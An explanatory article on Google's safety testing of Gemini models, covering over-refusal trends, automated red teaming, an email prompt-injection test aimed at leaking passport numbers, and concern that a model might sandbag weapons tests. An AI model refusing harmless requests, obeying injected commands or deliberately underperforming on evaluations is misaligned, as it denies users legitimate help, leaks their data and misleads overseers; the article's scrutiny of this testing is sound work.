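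The *Gemini 2.5* paper compares four newer models with Gemini 1.5 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer violations in English text than 1.5 Flash, but it scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness and following instructions. The 2.0 generation refused too many harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8% higher on helpfulness than 1.5 Pro, but had only 0.9% fewer violations.

Google measured 2.0 Flash against 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro against 1.5 Pro, so these figures can't show whether it gave up nearly all of its safety gains to make the model more helpful. 2.5 Flash is a fairer comparison with 2.0 Flash, because Google also measured it against 1.5 Flash. It had 8.2% fewer violations than 1.5 Flash and scored 13.6% higher on helpfulness. Google had therefore lost about a third of the earlier reduction in violations and gained a far more helpful model. Whether that was a good trade depends on how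 bad the extra violations were.

All four newer models produced more violations than their predecessors when a prompt included an image. The increases ranged from 1.8% to 6.4%, though Google reported no egregious violations.

### Attackers and judges

A fixed set of prompts covers only problems that somebody has already thought of, so Google also uses automated red teaming. Gemini models act as attackers, with instructions to reach a goal such as getting the target model to break a particular policy. An attacker writes a prompt in ordinary language, the target answers it, and judges, which are also Gemini models, score the answer. The attacker uses each score to improve its next attempt. Like users, attackers have no access to the target's internal workings.

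Google gives the attackers policy guidelines, trending topics and past problems to direct them toward likely failures. Policy experts help build their policies into the judges. Gemini also drafts extra guidelines, which people review before Google uses them. An attacker can look for prompts that make Gemini biased or unhelpful, as well as prompts that make it violate a policy.

For each area, the loop produces thousands of useful examples an hour. The developers turn these into new tests and training data, and product teams learn about problems before release. Google says the results have also helped it refine its policies.

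Google says an "internal Gemini team" constantly runs this kind of attack to look for security weaknesses. Google doesn't name the team, but it may be the Gemini Safety team or part of it, since that team's duties include designing tests that expose safety gaps.

The attackers, which are models that Google rewards for finding failures, got dangerous content out of Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.5% of the time and out of 2.5 Pro 24.3% of the time. Unhelpful answers fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. These rates don't measure how often ordinary users get dangerous answers, because hardly any ordinary user is trying to get one. They are useful mainly for comparing models, and the comparison is fair only if the attackers were equally good each time.

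2.5 Pro improved a lot under attack but only a little on the fixed tests. One likely reason is that the 24.3% covers only dangerous content, while the fixed tests cover the other policies too. Google's reviewers found that the new models' failures on the fixed tests were mostly responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for fiction. A model can become harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions while also becoming more willing to write a bigoted character in a historical novel.

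Google also tested how well Gemini resists commands hidden in an email. In 500 simulated conversations containing invented passport numbers, automated attacks tried to make Gemini send the numbers to a stranger. The most successful attack on 2.5 Pro worked in 63.8% of cases, compared with over 99% for the same attack on 1.5 Pro. The adversarial training had clearly helped, but 2.5 Pro still needed other protection.

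A weakness of automated red teaming is that the attacker, judge and target all belong to the same model family. If Gemini doesn't recognize a word as a slur in some dialect, the attacker is unlikely to use it and the judge is unlikely to flag it. This is a good reason to keep paying people to attack the model too.

### Tests the developers can't see

Specialists in Google's Trust and Safety organisation, outside the model development team, do this work, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). They look for weaknesses across the policies and desiderata. For the Gemini app, Google also uses external raters, whom it doesn't name, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also had the red teamers look for problems outside its strict policies, and they found "no egregious concerns".

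The specialists give the developers only high-level findings. Google followed the same principle in what *Gemini 2.5* calls assurance evaluations, which are internal tests that people outside the development team run to inform the release decision. The developers never see the individual prompts. They might learn, for example, that the model handles questions about self-harm badly when a photo is attached, but not which questions or photos were used. That makes the fault slower to fix. But if the developers had the prompts, they could train the model to pass those particular tests, and a good score would then be poor evidence of how it handles new prompts.

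The assurance tests on the 2.5 models found fewer violations than in earlier generations for most kinds of input. Prompts with images had a relatively high violation rate here too, although Google says the overall rates were low. Violations were slightly more common when the model's reasoning was visible.

The same tests cover fairness. One checks whether Gemini draws conclusions about people that a picture can't support, such as guessing from a portrait whether someone is honest. Gemini should decline to guess. The 2.5 models guessed less often than the 1.5 models, but they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. A team responsible for fairness would presumably want to fix this unequal treatment, even though the extra caution about darker-skinned people may prevent some racist guesses.

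Expert teams set separate child safety thresholds that a model has to meet before launch. Every Gemini 3 model discussed below met them, according to its model card. The cards don't give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how demanding they are. Google now reports these results under human red teaming, and its list of test types for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention assurance evaluations. Google may have merged the two types of test or only simplified the card.

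### Tests for severe misuse

Google tests separately for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches one such level if it can significantly help people with few resources to cause mass casualties. An alert threshold lies well below each level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. This assumption fails if abilities jump suddenly, so Google also tests whenever it detects a large jump.

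The models have been getting closer to these levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and passed an alert threshold. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 but completed none of a newer set of 13 from start to finish.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By August, the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached it, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Some experts testing that model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average result was modest and the model needed expert steering to give certain details. A more cautious company could have judged differently. Google wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro frontier safety report that its estimates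 of harm in such scenarios are highly uncertain.

Google released 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, the Frontier Safety Mitigation team's field. Such safeguards can also block requests from chemistry students and security engineers. Google says that when it strengthened its safeguards for 3.6 Flash, it also trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests.

In October 2026, Google tested Gemini 4 Argon and its safeguards. It assessed how much cyber, chemical and biological misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attempts to get around them. Outside testers examined weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also considered whether Argon might recognise a weapons test and deliberately do badly, which would make the model look safer than it is. Another severe risk is AI that speeds up its own development. Google found no significant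 acceleration of the research process as a whole, though some parts are becoming automated.

### Approval and release

Google reported the assurance results for Gemini 2.5 to its Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. Product teams also received the results and used them to plan extra protection such as safety filters. For instance, if a model does badly with images, a product team can add a filter for uploaded photos. App users may therefore see fewer violations than the model would produce without filters.

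Google doesn't run every test on every model. It didn't run the full frontier tests on Gemini 3 Flash because that model was less capable than 3 Pro, which had already stayed below the critical levels. It cleared 3.8 Flash based on the results for 3.7 Flash, after judging that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in the relevant areas. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but if that judgement is wrong, Google could release a model with a dangerous ability it hadn't tested for.

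Google can also release a model in stages. On 28 October it gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program while it gathered feedback and revised its guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It announced the general release on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Thirteen days is enough time to adjust a classifier, but it gives defenders little time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model.

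### Reading the scores on a model card

Google's model cards for the Gemini 3 series give automated test results as changes from an earlier model. The table shows two of the five measures. Its data come from the cards already mentioned and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Card published | Compared with | Text violations (percentage points) | Unjustified refusals (percentage points) |
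|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +1.1 |

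The cards don't give the rates behind these changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have broken a policy on 12% of the test prompts and 3 Pro on only 1.6%, which would be a huge improvement. But the same change could also be a drop from 50% to 39.6%, which would mean 3 Pro was still failing badly. The test prompts are probably much harder than everyday ones, so even the full rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

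The rows can't be added up, because the Pro and Flash models start from different baselines and Google keeps changing the prompts and the grading. Google warns in each card that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. For example, violations in languages other than English fell by 5.45 points with 3.6 Flash and rose by 5.4 points with 3.8 Flash. The rise may have undone the earlier improvement, or the newer test may be harder for both of the models it compares. Google called the rise a slight regression, which seems to understate it.

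The refusal column is also easy to misread. The cards describe the test as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that higher is better, and until May 2026 they marked improvements and regressions with colours rather than words. The +3.7 for Gemini 3 Pro is almost certainly a regression, because Google wrote "non-egregious" next to it, as it did next to increases in violations. From July the cards state that lower is better.

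Read this way, the table shows unjustified refusals rising in four Flash models in a row. All the increases are small, and Google describes refusals as low each time. But if rises and falls were equally likely, four rises in a row would happen by chance only one time in 16. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, Google DeepMind's card for a smaller model, attributes a similar rise to the model being more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. Together, these results are weak evidence that the Flash models are becoming a little too cautious again.

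### How bad were the failures?

Google says its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the "losses", apparently the cases counted against the new model, were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is plausible, because an automated grader can easily misclassify a historical novel as hate speech, and a model that answers more borderline requests will produce more answers that could be misclassified.

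However, Google used the same sentence in *Gemini 2.5* and in every card in the table, without saying how many answers its staff read, what share were false positives or what counts as egregious. An answer can break a policy without being egregious, and "overwhelmingly" still allows for a few serious failures. A grader that wrongly flags many answers may well also miss some harmful ones, and staff can't find those by reviewing only the flagged answers.

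The statement offers some reassurance that the reviewers didn't find many terrible answers, but it is not a good reason to ignore an increase in violations. A few anonymised examples and a count for each category would make it much more convincing.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics said this broke commitments Google made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

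Criticism continued after Google published the card later in April. The card lacked key results, such as details of red teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the "meager documentation" suggested a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might be withholding the results until the model was available to everyone. At the time, Google called the model a "preview" and offered it through AI Studio and Google Labs with some limits on use.

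The preview label is a weak excuse for publishing so little, because people could already use the model and a dangerous answer does the same damage whatever the company calls the release. Later that year, *Gemini 2.5* gave fuller results and reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which the public would have wanted to know. Google tested several versions up to June, so it is unclear whether the March version had already passed the threshold. The later results also don't show whether Google had finished testing before the launch.

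Google discloses much more about its top models in 2026. The Argon safety report is more than 90 pages long. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Argon card 13 October, the same day as Dragan and Popa's post on the model's safety.

The cards for smaller updates are still thin. The safety policies that apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash are listed in the card for 3 Pro, and to find them a reader has to go from the 3.8 Flash card through those for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash. The page that lists the cards has none for Carbon in a version whose newest entry is from 5 November. By that date the selected defenders had had access to Carbon for a week, but its general release was still five days away, so the missing card doesn't show whether Google had one ready for that release.
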